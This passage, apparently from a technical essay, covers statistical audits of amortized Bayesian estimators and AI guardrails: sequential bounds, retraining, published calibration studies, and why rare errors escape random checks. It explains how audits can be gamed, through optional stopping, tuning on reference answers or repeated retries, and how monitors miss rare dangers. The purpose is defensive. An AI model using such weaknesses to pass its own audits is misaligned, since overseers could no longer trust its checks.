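*Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) works out when a finite batch size tightens a related bound. The improvement is negligible while the number of checks is around the square root of the batch size, and substantial once the checks cover a large part of the batch. In small batches the auditor can need many fewer checks than with an unlimited batch, but still has to check most of the answers to rule out a handful of bad ones.

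A batch audit's bigger advantage is that it needs very few assumptions. As Waudby-Smith and Ramdas stress, the answers are fixed and only the order of the draws is random. As long as the draw is random, the bound holds even if the errors are clustered, all share one cause, or come from queries chosen to make the estimator fail. The bound covers only this batch, and extending it to next month's answers requires an assumption about next month's queries.

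### Bounding the average error

Counting deviations treats a gap of 0.04 the same as a gap of 0.9. An auditor might instead want to bound the average gap between the estimator and the reference. The absolute gap between two probabilities always lies between 0 and 1, and this is all that Hoeffding's inequality of 1963 requires. With confidence 1 − δ, the average gap over all queries is at most the average in the sample plus:

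√(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

With 1,000 checks and 95% confidence, this margin is 0.039. If the average gap in the sample is 0.004, the bound is 0.043, more than ten times that average. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, note that Hoeffding's interval does not narrow when the data vary little. Its width is always set for the worst case, in which half the gaps are 0 and half are 1.

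Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, improved on this by using the variance of the observed gaps, v. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives their margin as:

√(2v ln(2/δ) / n) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

Suppose the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.01. With 1,000 checks, the first term is 0.0009 and the second is 0.0086, so the bound on the average gap is about 0.0135. Hoeffding's inequality would need about 16,700 checks to get the same margin.

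Almost all of that margin comes from the second term, which doesn't shrink even when the gaps are all similar. That term allows for rare, large gaps that the sample missed. Better methods can reduce this allowance but not remove it. After 1,000 perfect matches, the estimator could still be off by nearly 1 on 0.3% of queries, so no valid 95% bound on the average gap can be below 0.003.

Log-odds gaps are harder to bound because they have no upper limit. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) explains that a guarantee at a finite sample size requires strong assumptions, such as a known limit on the variables or on their moments. Suppose an estimator is perfect except on one query in 10,000, where the reference gives 50% and the estimator gives 10⁻ᵏ. The log-odds gap on those queries is about 2.3k, which adds 0.00023k to the average. A sample of 1,000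 random checks has a 90% chance of missing all of those queries, and the average gap grows without limit as k increases.

The auditor could limit the gap by rounding every probability below one in a million up to that value, and every probability above 999,999 in a million down to that value. The largest possible gap in log-odds is then 27.6. But Hoeffding's margin is proportional to this maximum, and with 1,000 checks it is 1.07, equivalent to multiplying the odds by almost three.

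Bounding a percentile is usually more informative. The chance that 299 randomly chosen gaps all fall below the 99th percentile is less than 5%. So after 299 checks, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that at most 1% of queries have a log-odds gap larger than the largest one found. This works however large the gaps can get, but it doesn't limit how large they are in the worst 1% of queries.

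### Why an auditor can't stop when the result looks good

The bounds so far assume that the auditor fixed the number of checks in advance. In practice, an auditor may be tempted to watch the results and stop when they look good. Suppose an estimator has an error rate of exactly 1%, and the auditor wants to show that the rate is lower. The auditor runs 299 checks and passes the estimator if there are no errors. Otherwise, the auditor continues to 473 checks in total and passes it if there is only one error, then to 628 with two errors allowed, then to 773 with three.

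Each of these plans on its own passes the estimator at most 5% of the time. An auditor who uses them one after another gives it several chances:

| Checks so far | Errors allowed | Chance that the estimator has passed by now |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 473 | 1 | 7.6% |
| 628 | 2 | 9.3% |
| 773 | 3 | 10.7% |

After four looks, the chance is more than double what the auditor intended, and it rises toward 100% if the auditor keeps looking. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) describes the same mistake in online experiments, where companies often monitor results continuously with methods made for a fixed sample.

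Stopping early when the results look bad is harmless if the auditor then fails the estimator, since this can't cause a bad estimator to pass. The risk of passing a bad estimator increases if the auditor can keep checking after a bad result and stop after a good one.

### Betting against a high error rate

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas avoid this problem by treating the audit as a series of bets. To rule out an error rate of e, the auditor starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and bets before each check that it will come back clean. If the auditor stakes everything, a clean check multiplies the capital by 1/(1 − e) and an error reduces it to 0. These odds are fair if the error rate is e, because the expected capital after the first check is then (1 − e) × 1/(1 − e) + e × 0 = 1, the same as the starting capital.

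A process like this, which never goes below zero, starts at 1 and stays the same on average, is a test martingale. In 1939 Jean Ville proved that such a process has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ. So if the error rate is e or more, the auditor's capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If it does reach 20, the auditor can stop immediately and rule out an error rate of e or more at 95% confidence.

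For e = 1%, each clean check multiplies the capital by 1.0101, so the capital is 19.99 after 298 clean checks and 20.19 after 299. The fixed-size audit also needs 299 checks, because (1/(1 − e))ⁿ reaches 20 exactly when (1 − e)ⁿ falls to 0.05. Allowing the audit to stop at any time therefore doesn't increase the number of checks needed when there are no errors.

The weakness of staking everything is that one error ends the game. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas keep each stake below the maximum, and suggest a cap of a half or three quarters of it. The capital then survives errors but grows more slowly:

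| Share of capital staked | After a clean check | After an error | Checks to reach 20 with no errors | Checks to reach 20 with one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | × 1.0101 | × 0 | 299 | never |
| 90% | × 1.0091 | × 0.1 | 332 | 587 |
| 50% | × 1.0051 | × 0.5 | 595 | 734 |

A fixed plan that allows one error needs 473 checks, so flexibility does require extra checks once errors occur. If the estimator's true error rate is q, the capital grows fastest in the long run when the auditor stakes a share 1 − q/e of it. For q = 0.1% and e = 1%, that share is 90%, and the capital reaches 20 after roughly 450 checks on average. The auditor doesn't know q beforehand but can adjust the stake as results come in, and the guarantee holds for any rule that sets each stake before the auditor sees the next result.

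To get a bound instead of a yes-or-no answer, the auditor plays a separate game against every possible error rate, using the same checks for all of them. At any moment, the rates against which the capital has not reached 20 form a range. There is at least a 95% chance that the range contains the correct rate throughout the audit. Statisticians call the series of ranges a confidence sequence. Howard and colleagues find that its intervals can be less than twice as wide as the usual approximate interval for a fixed sample.

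In their paper on finite batches, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas give another method, which doesn't require the auditor to choose stakes. The auditor puts a prior on the error rate, updates it after every check and rules out any rate whose posterior density has dropped to a twentieth of its prior density or less. The ratio of prior to posterior density at the correct rate behaves like a gambler's capital in a fair game, so the 95% guarantee holds even if the prior is badly wrong, although the audit then takes longer. With a prior that treats all error rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the auditor needs 984 clean checks to rule out an error rate of 1%.

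Betting also works for a finite batch, but the odds change as fewer answers remain unchecked. Suppose the auditor is betting against the claim that a batch of 10,000 contains 100 bad answers. After 200 clean checks, those 100 would have to be among the remaining 9,800, so the fair odds for the next check are based on an error rate of 1.02% instead of 1%. An auditor who stakes everything on each check has 20 times the starting money after 294 clean checks, which matches the fixed-size result for that batch. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas note that election auditors have used a similar martingale, which the statistician Philip Stark credits to Harold Kaplan.

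### What has to be true for the bounds to hold

The auditor must choose the checks at random, in a way that neither the estimator nor the people sending queries can predict. If some answers are more likely to be drawn than others, the auditor must know each answer's probability of being drawn and weight the results to correct for it. The auditor must also keep unfinished checks in the count. With 995 clean checks and 5 unfinished ones, counting the 5 as errors gives an upper bound of 1.05% on the error rate.

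The estimator has to stay the same throughout. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas prove that the betting game is fair only if the expected result of the next check, given all the earlier ones, stays constant. If it changes, Howard and colleagues show that the method still bounds the average error rate over the checks so far, but the latest version can be worse than that average. Suppose an auditor runs 900 checks, the developer updates the network, and the auditor runs 100 more. If all 1,000 checks find no errors, the average error rate over them is below 0.30% with 95% confidence, but the 100 checks of the new version only show that its error rate is below 3%.

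A bound on future errors also requires future queries to follow a stated distribution. If no query becomes more than five times as likely as it was during the audit, the error rate can rise by at most a factor of five, so a bound of 0.3% becomes 1.5%. No such factor exists for a kind of query that never came up during the audit, and the estimator could be wrong on every query of that kind.

The confidence level applies to one claim at a time. Suppose an auditor tests the estimator separately for 20 groups of customers, and its error rate is exactly 1% in each. With 299 checks per group, there is about a 64% chance that at least one group passes with no errors. To keep the chance of any false pass below 5%, the auditor can use δ = 0.25% for each group, which takes 597 clean checks per group.

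### What to redo after retraining

After the model is retrained, the auditor has to draw new checks and, in a betting audit, start again with a capital of 1. Carrying over the old capital would count the previous version's clean record in favor of the new one.

The old reference answers may still be useful because they depend on the model and the data, not on the network. Checking the new version of the network against them takes only one forward pass per query. The comparison is fair only if the developers didn't train on those answers or use them to choose between versions. If they retrained the network on the errors the audit found, it may have learned those particular answers without improving on similar queries. An auditor can guard against this by keeping some reference answers secret, but those answers no longer give a fair test once developers use the scores on them to choose between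 versions.

The Scientist AI Predictor approximates a posterior based on n observations, so retraining it with additional observations may change the correct answers. The auditor then has to rerun the reference computations as well.

If the model and the data have stayed the same, the auditor can also compare the two versions of the network directly. Suppose the old version was within 0.03 of the reference on all but 0.3% of queries, and the new version is within 0.01 of the old one on all but 0.2%. The new version is then within 0.04 of the reference on all but 0.5%. Measuring how often the versions disagree requires no reference computations, so the auditor can do it on millions of queries. This works well after a small update, but after a large one the versions may disagree so often that only a new audit is worthwhile.

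Each time developers retrain after a failed audit, they get another chance to pass by luck. If ten versions in a row all have an error rate of 1%, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them passes a 299-check audit. The auditor can keep the total chance of a lucky pass within 5% by allowing 2.5% for the first attempt, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous amount for each one after that. Ruling out a 1% error rate then takes 368 clean checks on the first attempt, 437 on the second and 505 on the third.

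## What have checks found in amortized estimators already in use?

Developers usually test an amortized estimator on simulated data, screen out real datasets that look unusual, and compare some of its estimates for the rest with MCMC. Most published tests are not random audits. They have found serious errors in estimators that had passed other tests, but they seldom show how common the errors are.

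In 2021, Lueckmann, Boelts and colleagues published *Benchmarking Simulation-Based Inference*, a set of shared problems for comparing such methods. Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues warned in *A Crisis in Simulation-Based Inference?* (2022) that learned posteriors can be overconfident, meaning narrower than the correct ones. Li and colleagues cite both papers to support the claim that amortized inference has limited reliability on any single dataset. In 2023, Dax, Green and colleagues used importance sampling to correct a network's posteriors for gravitational-wave signals. Later work added ways to tell whether such a correction has succeeded.

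### Simulation-based calibration

Before applying a network to real data, developers usually run simulation-based calibration. Cook, Gelman and Rubin proposed an early version in 2006, and *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the current one. The developer draws a value of the unknown from the prior, simulates a dataset from that value, and takes perhaps 1,000 draws from the network's posterior for that dataset. The developer then computes the share of those draws below the original value, and repeats the procedure for a few hundred simulated datasets.

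If the network returns the correct posterior, the original value is one more draw from it, so its rank among the 1,000 draws is equally likely to be anything from first to last. The ranks from many datasets should then be spread evenly. If the network is overconfident, too many ranks fall at the two ends. For example, if each posterior is a bell curve half as wide as it should be, its 95% intervals contain the original value only 67% of the time.

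The test needs no reference computation because the simulation supplies the true value of the unknown. But the simulation doesn't supply the correct posterior probability for any dataset, so the test can only assess the network's answers on average, and an estimator can pass it while being wrong on every query.

In the toy model from the first section, 75% of the simulated cases are true, so an estimator that ignores the reading and always answers with the prior probability, 0.75, is perfectly calibrated. But the correct answer changes with the reading, so the estimator would fail an audit with a tolerance of 0.03 on nearly every query.

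Säilynoja and colleagues recommend ranking the likelihood of the data as well as the unknowns, a remedy from earlier work by Modrák and colleagues. In the toy model, the developer compares the likelihood of the reading under the original value with its likelihood under a draw from the estimator. When the two values differ, the original value has the higher likelihood half the time if the estimator is correct. With the estimator that always answers 0.75, the original value has the higher likelihood 84% of the time, because the reading depends on that value and the estimator's draws don't depend on the reading.

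Li and colleagues' workflow ranks each unknown separately by default. It also plots the network's estimates against the values that generated the data, to catch a network that ignores the data. An estimator that always returned the prior would produce a flat line on that plot.

Opposite errors can also cancel across datasets. Suppose the original value is above the estimator's median 75% of the time on half of all datasets and 25% of the time on the other half. Overall, it is above the median 50% of the time, and the rest of the rank distribution can even out in the same way.

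Errors on a small share of datasets are hard to see for a different reason: they barely change the overall average. Suppose the original value is above the median 75% of the time on 5% of datasets and 50% of the time on the rest. The overall rate is then 51.25%, an excess of 1.25 percentage points over 50%. Li and colleagues used 200 simulated datasets for their calibration tests, which would give this rate a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. Making the excess twice as large as the standard error would take about 6,400 datasets.

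### Screening and repair

After calibration, the workflow of Li and colleagues screens each real dataset for signs that it is out of distribution, meaning unlike the simulated data used in training. The network compresses the dataset to a short list of numbers, s, which had 16 entries in three of their four applications. If μ is the average of these lists over the training data and Σ is their covariance matrix, the distance of a dataset from the centre is:

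D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

This is the Mahalanobis distance. With one number, it is how many standard deviations the dataset is from the average, and with several, it also accounts for correlations between them. Because the cut-off is the 95th percentile of the training distances, the screen flags about 5% of ordinary datasets.

A flagged dataset goes on to Pareto-smoothed importance sampling. For a dataset y, let q(θ|y) be the density that the network gives to a possible value θ of the unknowns. Each draw from the network gets the weight:

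w = p(y|θ) p(θ) / q(θ|y)

This is the importance weight from the first section, with the network as the proposal. A few very large weights can dominate the corrected answer, and ordinary importance sampling has no built-in way to detect this. The Pareto-smoothed version fits a heavy-tailed distribution, the generalized Pareto, to the largest weights and replaces them with smoother values from the fit. With 2,000 draws, it fits and replaces the largest 134 weights.

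The diagnostic k̂ is the shape parameter of the fitted generalized Pareto distribution. Such a distribution has a finite variance only if its shape parameter is below 0.5, and a finite mean only if it is below 1. Datasets with a k̂ above the cut-off of 0.7 go to MCMC.

A low k̂ means that importance sampling can probably correct the network's draws. It doesn't mean that the draws were accurate before the correction.

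### Results on 34,526 datasets

Li and colleagues tried the workflow on four problems:

- Fitting a distribution of extreme values, with three unknowns. They simulated 1,000 test datasets from a prior twice as wide as the one used in training, to imitate unfamiliar data.
- Predicting yes-or-no outcomes from known inputs, with ten unknowns. This problem comes from the 2021 benchmark. The 10,000 test datasets came from the same prior as the training data.
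- Fitting curves that relate the strength of a stimulus to the chance of a correct response, with five unknowns. The 8,526 datasets came from experiments on mice.
- Fitting a drift-diffusion model, which describes a choice between two options as noisy evidence that accumulates until it reaches a boundary. The model had six unknowns, and the data came from 15,000 people who took an online psychology test.

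| Problem | Accepted after screening | Accepted after importance sampling | Accepted after MCMC | Unresolved | Workflow, minutes | MCMC for all, estimated minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme values | 523 of 1,000 | 357 of 477 | 87 of 120 | 33 | 15 | 85 |
| Yes-or-no outcomes | 9,519 of 10,000 | 425 of 481 | 56 of 56 | 0 | 5 | 688 |
| Stimulus curves | 7,213 of 8,526 | 1,215 of 1,313 | 69 of 98 | 29 | 37 | 2,217 |
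| Decision model | 13,498 of 15,000 | 827 of 1,502 | 554 of 675 | 121 | 659 | 11,594 |

The workflow's times include training. Over the four problems, the workflow took about half a day, compared with an estimated ten days to run MCMC on every dataset. In the decision model, MCMC on just 675 datasets took 526 of the 659 minutes.

The share of datasets the screen flagged varied as expected. It was 48% for the extreme-value datasets, which were unfamiliar by design, 15% and 10% for the real datasets, and 4.8% for the yes-or-no problem. The flags in the yes-or-no problem were all false alarms in the sense that every dataset there came from the training distribution.

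Li and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing draws from each step with reference draws from a carefully tuned MCMC sampler, using up to 100 datasets for each type of draw. One measure, the Wasserstein distance, is roughly how far one method's draws have to move to match the other's. The other measure is the share of the two distributions that doesn't overlap, averaged over the unknowns, and they treat values below 0.2 as good.

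The network's draws were much worse on flagged datasets than on accepted ones, except in the yes-or-no problem. Importance sampling made the answers for flagged datasets almost as accurate as those from MCMC, and therefore better than the answers for accepted datasets. Most accepted answers were still good by the paper's standard, but some were poor.

That standard is loose for an audit of probabilities. If two distributions for an unknown have a non-overlap of 0.2, they give some event probabilities that differ by 20 percentage points. In the running example of two theories about harm, suppose an estimator omits the second theory, which has a posterior probability of 0.1. Its non-overlap would be at most 0.1 on each unknown, so its draws would count as good, even though its estimate of the chance of harm would be about fifty times too low.

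### How many accepted answers could be wrong?

A comparison on 100 datasets can't rule out many errors among 13,498 accepted answers. If an auditor had drawn 100 of the decision model's accepted datasets at random and found no deviations, up to about 3% of the accepted answers, or about 400 people, could still be wrong by the zero-failure bound from the previous section. If three of the 100 had been wrong, the upper bound would be 7.6%, or about 1,000 people.

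Li and colleagues examined more datasets in a supplementary study, around 1,000 for each problem. In the three problems with unfamiliar or real data, the network's error tended to grow with a dataset's distance from the centre of the training data, but the network also gave poor answers on some datasets near the centre. In the yes-or-no problem, errors tended to shrink slightly with distance. The study plots these errors but doesn't count how many accepted answers have errors above a fixed tolerance.

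Making the screen stricter, so that 50% of the training data fell beyond the cut-off instead of 1%, improved the typical accuracy of the accepted answers only slightly. The screen can't remove errors unrelated to distance.

The yes-or-no problem also offers a rough guide to how many accepted answers might need correction. Importance sampling failed on 56 of the 481 flagged datasets (12%), even though all 481 came from the training distribution. If it failed equally often on the 9,519 accepted datasets, about 1,100 of them would fail. This is only a rough guess, because the flagged datasets were the most distant ones, and a posterior with a high k̂ can still be accurate enough for most purposes. Running importance sampling on 100 random accepted datasets would have given a much better estimate in about five seconds.

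For high-stakes uses, Li and colleagues recommend running importance sampling on every dataset. In the decision model, this step took 47 minutes for 1,502 datasets, so the other 13,498 would take about seven hours. The total would rise to about 18 hours, plus any additional MCMC runs. That is still less than a tenth of the estimated time for running MCMC on every dataset.

A random audit would have taken less computing time. MCMC took about 46 seconds per dataset, so checking 299 randomly chosen accepted answers would have taken just under four hours. If the audit had found no errors, the bound on the error rate would have been 1% instead of 3%.

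Li and colleagues had already done much of the computation needed to estimate the error rate among accepted datasets. They had prepared reference draws for 5,000 of the test datasets, or for all 1,000 in the extreme-value problem. If the 5,000 were chosen at random, screening would have accepted about 4,500 of them in the decision model. Counting the deviations among those 4,500 would have given the error rate to within a fraction of a percentage point.

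### A region that the network never proposes

k̂ can't reveal a theory that the network never proposes. If the network reproduces the first theory's part of the posterior perfectly and gives the second theory no probability, the correct posterior is 0.9 times the network's density wherever the network produces draws. Likelihood times prior equals the posterior times p(y), the total probability of the data, so dividing by the network's density gives every draw the same weight, exactly 0.9 × p(y).

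A perfect estimator would also produce equal weights, so k̂ doesn't detect the problem. The missing theory affects only the size of the weights, whose average estimates p(y) and is 10% too low. But the auditor can't see that it is too low without knowing p(y), the intractable total that importance sampling was meant to avoid computing. More draws don't help, because they all have the same weight.

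Li and colleagues argue that the usual training objective makes such omissions less likely, because its logarithmic penalty is severe when the network gives almost no probability to the value that generated the data. If a network gives the second theory a probability of 1 in 100,000, its penalty is 11.5 each time that theory is correct, compared with 2.3 for a probability of 1 in 10. Undertrained networks therefore tend to spread probability too widely, and importance sampling can usually correct that when there aren't too many unknowns.

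This protection depends on how often the theory comes up in training. The decision model used 100,000 simulated datasets. A theory that generates one dataset in 100,000 has a 37% chance of never appearing in a training set of that size, and training then does not penalize the network for omitting it. Li and colleagues also caution that the training loss doesn't account for whether a network has covered every peak of a posterior, and advise developers to track other diagnostics alongside it.

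### Eleven participants in a reaction-time experiment

A smaller study ran the reference computation on every real dataset. Kucharský and Bürkner (2025), in *Amortized Bayesian Mixture Models*, trained networks for models in which each observation comes from one of several hidden processes. They compared the networks' posteriors with MCMC using a classifier two-sample test, which mixes draws from the two methods and trains a second network to tell which method each draw came from. An accuracy of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance.

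If a classifier is right with probability a on an equal mixture of two kinds of draws, the probability of some event differs by at least 2a − 1 between the two distributions. One such event is that the classifier attributes the draw to MCMC. Apart from sampling error in the measured accuracy, an accuracy of 0.53 implies a gap of at least 0.06, and an accuracy of 0.71 implies a gap of at least 0.42.

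The classifier's accuracy was 0.53 on one simulated example and 0.56 on the other, so the network and MCMC nearly agreed. The third application used real data from 11 people who made 400 quick decisions each. The model assumes that a person switches between guessing and deliberate responding. Simulation-based calibration on 1,000 simulated datasets found no problem with the network.

The real data gave mixed results. Kucharský and Bürkner screened each dataset with a test similar in purpose to the Mahalanobis distance and treated p-values below 0.1 as failures. They then computed k̂ and the classifier's accuracy. The table's last column is 2a − 1.

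| Participant | Screening p-value | k̂ | Classifier accuracy | Smallest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.025 | 3.81 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| G | 0.072 | 1.61 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| K | 0.060 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| D | 0.168 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.084 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.664 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.12 |

The other five participants passed both diagnostics, with classifier accuracies between 0.55 and 0.65.

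For participants A and G, the network's posterior was too far from the MCMC posterior for importance sampling to correct. A's data implied that two of the unknowns had values in the tails of the prior, where the network had little training data, and the network severely underestimated both. K was borderline, and importance sampling could probably correct it with enough draws. B failed the screen, but importance sampling could correct the small bias in the network's answer.

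Dataset D is the most interesting case for an auditor. It passed the screen, so the workflow of Li and colleagues would have accepted the network's answer without correction. Yet the classifier could distinguish the network's draws from the MCMC draws 71% of the time. The k̂ of 0.41 suggests that importance sampling would have fixed the error, but the screening result gave no reason to use it.

Two of the 11 checks found failures that could not be repaired, a rate of 18%. If the participants were a random sample of future users, the 95% upper bound on that rate would be 47%, but 11 checks are too few for a useful bound. There was no need to sample participants for checking, because MCMC took only about 15 minutes for the whole group, compared with 40 seconds for the network.

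The network's errors also mattered less for some questions than for others. Kucharský and Bürkner used a separate network to estimate the probability that participant A was guessing on each of the 400 trials. These probabilities nearly matched those from MCMC, even though the network relied on badly biased estimates of the model's parameters. The two ways of responding were different enough that the bias hardly affected the classification. Checking only the trial-by-trial probabilities would therefore miss the bias in A's parameter estimates.

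### Calibration around one dataset

Ordinary calibration tests average over every dataset the prior can generate. Säilynoja and colleagues developed a version that concentrates on datasets similar to the one at hand. The analyst draws a parameter value from the network's posterior for the real data, simulates a new dataset from that value, and gives the network both datasets to get an updated posterior. If the network is correct, the original value is again equally likely to take any rank among draws from the updated posterior.

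The test relies on the fact that, in Bayesian updating, the posterior from one dataset serves as the prior for the next. It requires hundreds of slow runs with MCMC but takes only a few seconds with an amortized estimator. However, the network must accept datasets about twice as large as the original.

Säilynoja and colleagues applied the test to two networks for models that combine people's decisions with measurements of their brain activity. Both networks passed the ordinary test. The researchers then tested each network around two real datasets. The first network had minor calibration problems on one dataset and none on the other. The second network was severely miscalibrated on both datasets for one of its unknowns, the average time the brain takes to encode what the person sees.

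The same approach exposed problems in MCMC, which usually serves as the reference. It was tried on a model of 50 groups with five observations each, which statisticians can write in two mathematically equivalent ways. MCMC passed the ordinary test with both versions, but it was miscalibrated with one version around a dataset where the groups differed a lot, and with the other around a dataset where they differed very little. An auditor using the wrong version could have blamed the network for the reference's error. In this example, the sampler's convergence warnings also pointed to the problem.

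The tests can also disagree in the other direction. In a model of hare and lynx populations, the ordinary test found miscalibration, but the test around the historical data from 1900 to 1920 didn't. The prior allowed many unrealistic combinations of birth and death rates, and MCMC had trouble with the datasets they produced. Those failures don't matter if the goal is only to analyze the historical record.

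Säilynoja and colleagues say that passing their test is necessary but not sufficient for trusting an answer. A network that always returns the prior passes this version too if the analyst ranks only the unknowns. The researchers consider it very unlikely that a biased method would stay consistent as more data arrive, but a method whose prior omits a theory does so. Suppose a network computes perfect posteriors from a prior that leaves out the second theory. All the simulated data then come from the first theory, and the updated posterior is correct for such data. The ranks are therefore evenly spread, and ranking the likelihood as well doesn't reveal the omission.

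The ordinary test can detect this omission because it draws from the full prior. If the second theory has a prior probability of 10%, about 20 of 200 simulated datasets come from it, and the network gets all of them badly wrong. If its prior probability is 1 in 1,000, there is an 82% chance that none of the 200 datasets come from it.

### The local classifier test

Another way to judge a single answer is the local classifier two-sample test, which Linhart, Gramfort and Rodrigues introduced in 2023. Unlike the test in the reaction-time study, it needs no MCMC draws. The analyst simulates many pairs of an unknown and a dataset, then makes a second set by replacing each unknown with a draw from the network's posterior for the same dataset. The analyst trains a classifier to distinguish the two sets, then checks whether its output for a particular real dataset is close to 0.5 at every possible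 value of the unknown.

In the toy model, this test detects the error in the estimator that always outputs 0.75 and shows which readings are affected. For a reading of 0.5, the correct probability of "true" is 0.525. An ideal classifier would give a pair with the value "true" a 0.525/(0.525 + 0.75) = 41% chance of being an original pair, and a pair with the value "false" a 66% chance. For a reading of 1, where 0.75 is correct, both chances would be 50%.

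Li and colleagues explain that, with an ideal classifier, an estimator is accurate if and only if it passes this test. They warn that in practice the results can depend heavily on the classifier's design, its calibration and how much simulated data it gets compared with the estimator. A classifier that has learned nothing outputs 0.5 for every pair, which looks like a pass. The risk of a false pass is greatest for unusual datasets, because the simulations contain few similar examples. The estimator is also most likely to be wrong on these datasets.

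### Outliers and failed reference runs

*Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (Wu, Radev and Tuerlinckx, 2024) compared a network with MCMC on 500 simulated datasets from a simple drift-diffusion model. The two methods were about equally accurate. For the rate at which evidence accumulates, the typical error was 0.113 with the network and 0.115 with MCMC. For the other two unknowns, the network's posteriors were on average 12% and 25% wider than MCMC's, so they slightly overstated the uncertainty.

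These figures cover only 471 of the 500 datasets. Wu and colleagues excluded the other 29 from the comparison for all methods because MCMC failed its convergence test on them. That is reasonable when comparing average accuracy, but an auditor would have to count the 29 as unresolved. Even if the network had matched MCMC on all 471, its error rate over the 500 could be as high as 5.8%. Datasets on which MCMC fails to converge may well be difficult for the network too.

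The comparison also used clean data, but real experiments contain mistakes, such as someone accidentally pressing a button 10 milliseconds after a trial begins. Wu and colleagues found that adding a single false reaction time to a dataset of 200 trials could substantially change the estimates. Very short times made the network underestimate how long people need to perceive the stimulus and press the button, and overestimate how much evidence they require before deciding.

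Some of this effect comes from the model, not the network. Wu and colleagues show this with a simpler problem, estimating the average of a bell curve with a known standard deviation of 1. Adding one false reading of 100 to 20 ordinary readings shifts the correct posterior average by about 4.5, and the network's estimate moved almost exactly as much. An audit would find no deviation, because the false reading shifts the reference result too.

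When the data included several very short reaction times, the network itself made an error, returning negative posterior averages for the time people need to perceive and respond. The model doesn't allow negative values for this time, so a negative average must be wrong. Checking that the answer lies in the permitted range would catch this error without any reference computation.

Wu and colleagues made the network less sensitive to outliers by replacing 10% of the observations in the training data with draws from a different distribution. A distribution that often produces extreme values worked best, and trained the network to give those values little weight. This changes the model as well as the network. A reference computation that still assumed clean data would disagree with the new network whenever an outlier appeared, so an auditor using it would count the improvement as errors.

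## Why can a rare error on an important query escape random checks?

Random checks find errors in proportion to how common they are, regardless of how much damage each one could do. Suppose an estimator has answered a million queries, and ten of the answers are badly wrong because the network learned those cases poorly. With an audit fraction of 1%, each bad answer has a 99% chance of escaping. All ten escape with probability 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, so the audit has less than a 10% chance of finding even one.

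### A few bad answers among a million

If B answers are bad and the auditor checks a fraction f of all answers, the chance of finding at least one bad answer is about 1 − (1 − f)ᴮ. For a 95% chance, the auditor has to check a fraction 1 − 0.05^(1/B).

| Bad answers in a million | Chance that a 1% audit finds at least one | Audit fraction for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 95% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 26% |
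| 100 | 63% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 0.30% |

At two minutes per check, auditing 26% of a million answers would take about a year of computing. Finding one of the ten bad answers also wouldn't correct the other nine unless the auditor could work out what they have in common.

The audit correctly bounds the error rate. Ten errors in a million queries is a rate of 0.001%, and 10,000 clean checks only support an upper bound of 0.03%, or 300 errors. But an error rate gives every query the same weight. Suppose one estimator is wrong on 1,000 of a million queries, each with a stake of $10, and another is wrong on a single query with a stake of $10 million. A 1% audit will almost certainly find errors in the first, which could lose $10,000, but has a 99% chance of finding none in the second, which could lose a thousand times as much.

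Tests of language models face the same difficulty. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that a typical evaluation uses hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If one query in a million causes a failure, an evaluation with 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of including one, but a billion queries produce about 1,000 failures. An evaluation can therefore miss failures that occur in deployment, even if its queries come from the same distribution as the real ones.

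### A small class where every answer is wrong

A neural network's errors are rarely spread evenly across queries. Suppose 0.01% of queries concern one unusual family of chemicals, and the estimator gets all of these wrong but makes no other errors. Then 1,000 random checks will find no errors about 90% of the time, and the auditor will correctly report that the error rate is below 0.3%. That bound would allow the estimator to be wrong on every query in about thirty families of this size.

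If the overall error rate is at most e and a class makes up a share s of the queries, the error rate within the class can be as high as e/s. With e = 0.3%, that is 3% for a class with 10% of the queries and 30% for a class with 1%. If a class has less than 0.3% of the queries, every answer in it could be wrong. Ruling out an error rate of 1% within a class with 95% confidence takes 299 checks on queries from that class, all without errors. If the class makes up one query in 10,000, an auditor who samples at random from all queries would need about three million checks to get that many from the class.

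A class that is rare in use is often rare in training too, so the network has few examples to learn it from.

For a guardrail, the dangerous actions may be the small class. In Bengio and colleagues' slot machine experiment, for instance, a guardrail's estimates could be high enough for most actions but too low for the dangerous ones.

Records that combine different kinds of error can hide a high error rate on rare but important queries. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned movement or intervenes. Its made-up log for one type of driving contains 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two missed alarms. The rest are correct. A log that recorded only "correct" or "wrong" would show an error rate of 0.008%. But if only 100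 of those decisions called for an intervention, the monitor missed 2% of the dangers, and the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 6.2%.

Salako and Muhammad find that records containing no failures of the type being assessed can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively. An audit of a guardrail should therefore compare the number of times it underestimated harm with the number of dangerous actions checked. A random sample of 1,000 actions may contain two or three dangerous ones.

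### When the mix of queries changes

A small class can also grow. The earlier example of a fivefold change in the queries follows a general rule. Let q(x) be the share of queries that were of type x during the audit, and q′(x) the share afterwards. If the estimator is wrong on a fixed set of query types, its new error rate is the sum of q′(x) over that set. Each q′(x) equals q(x) multiplied by the ratio q′(x)/q(x). If M is the largest of these ratios, then:

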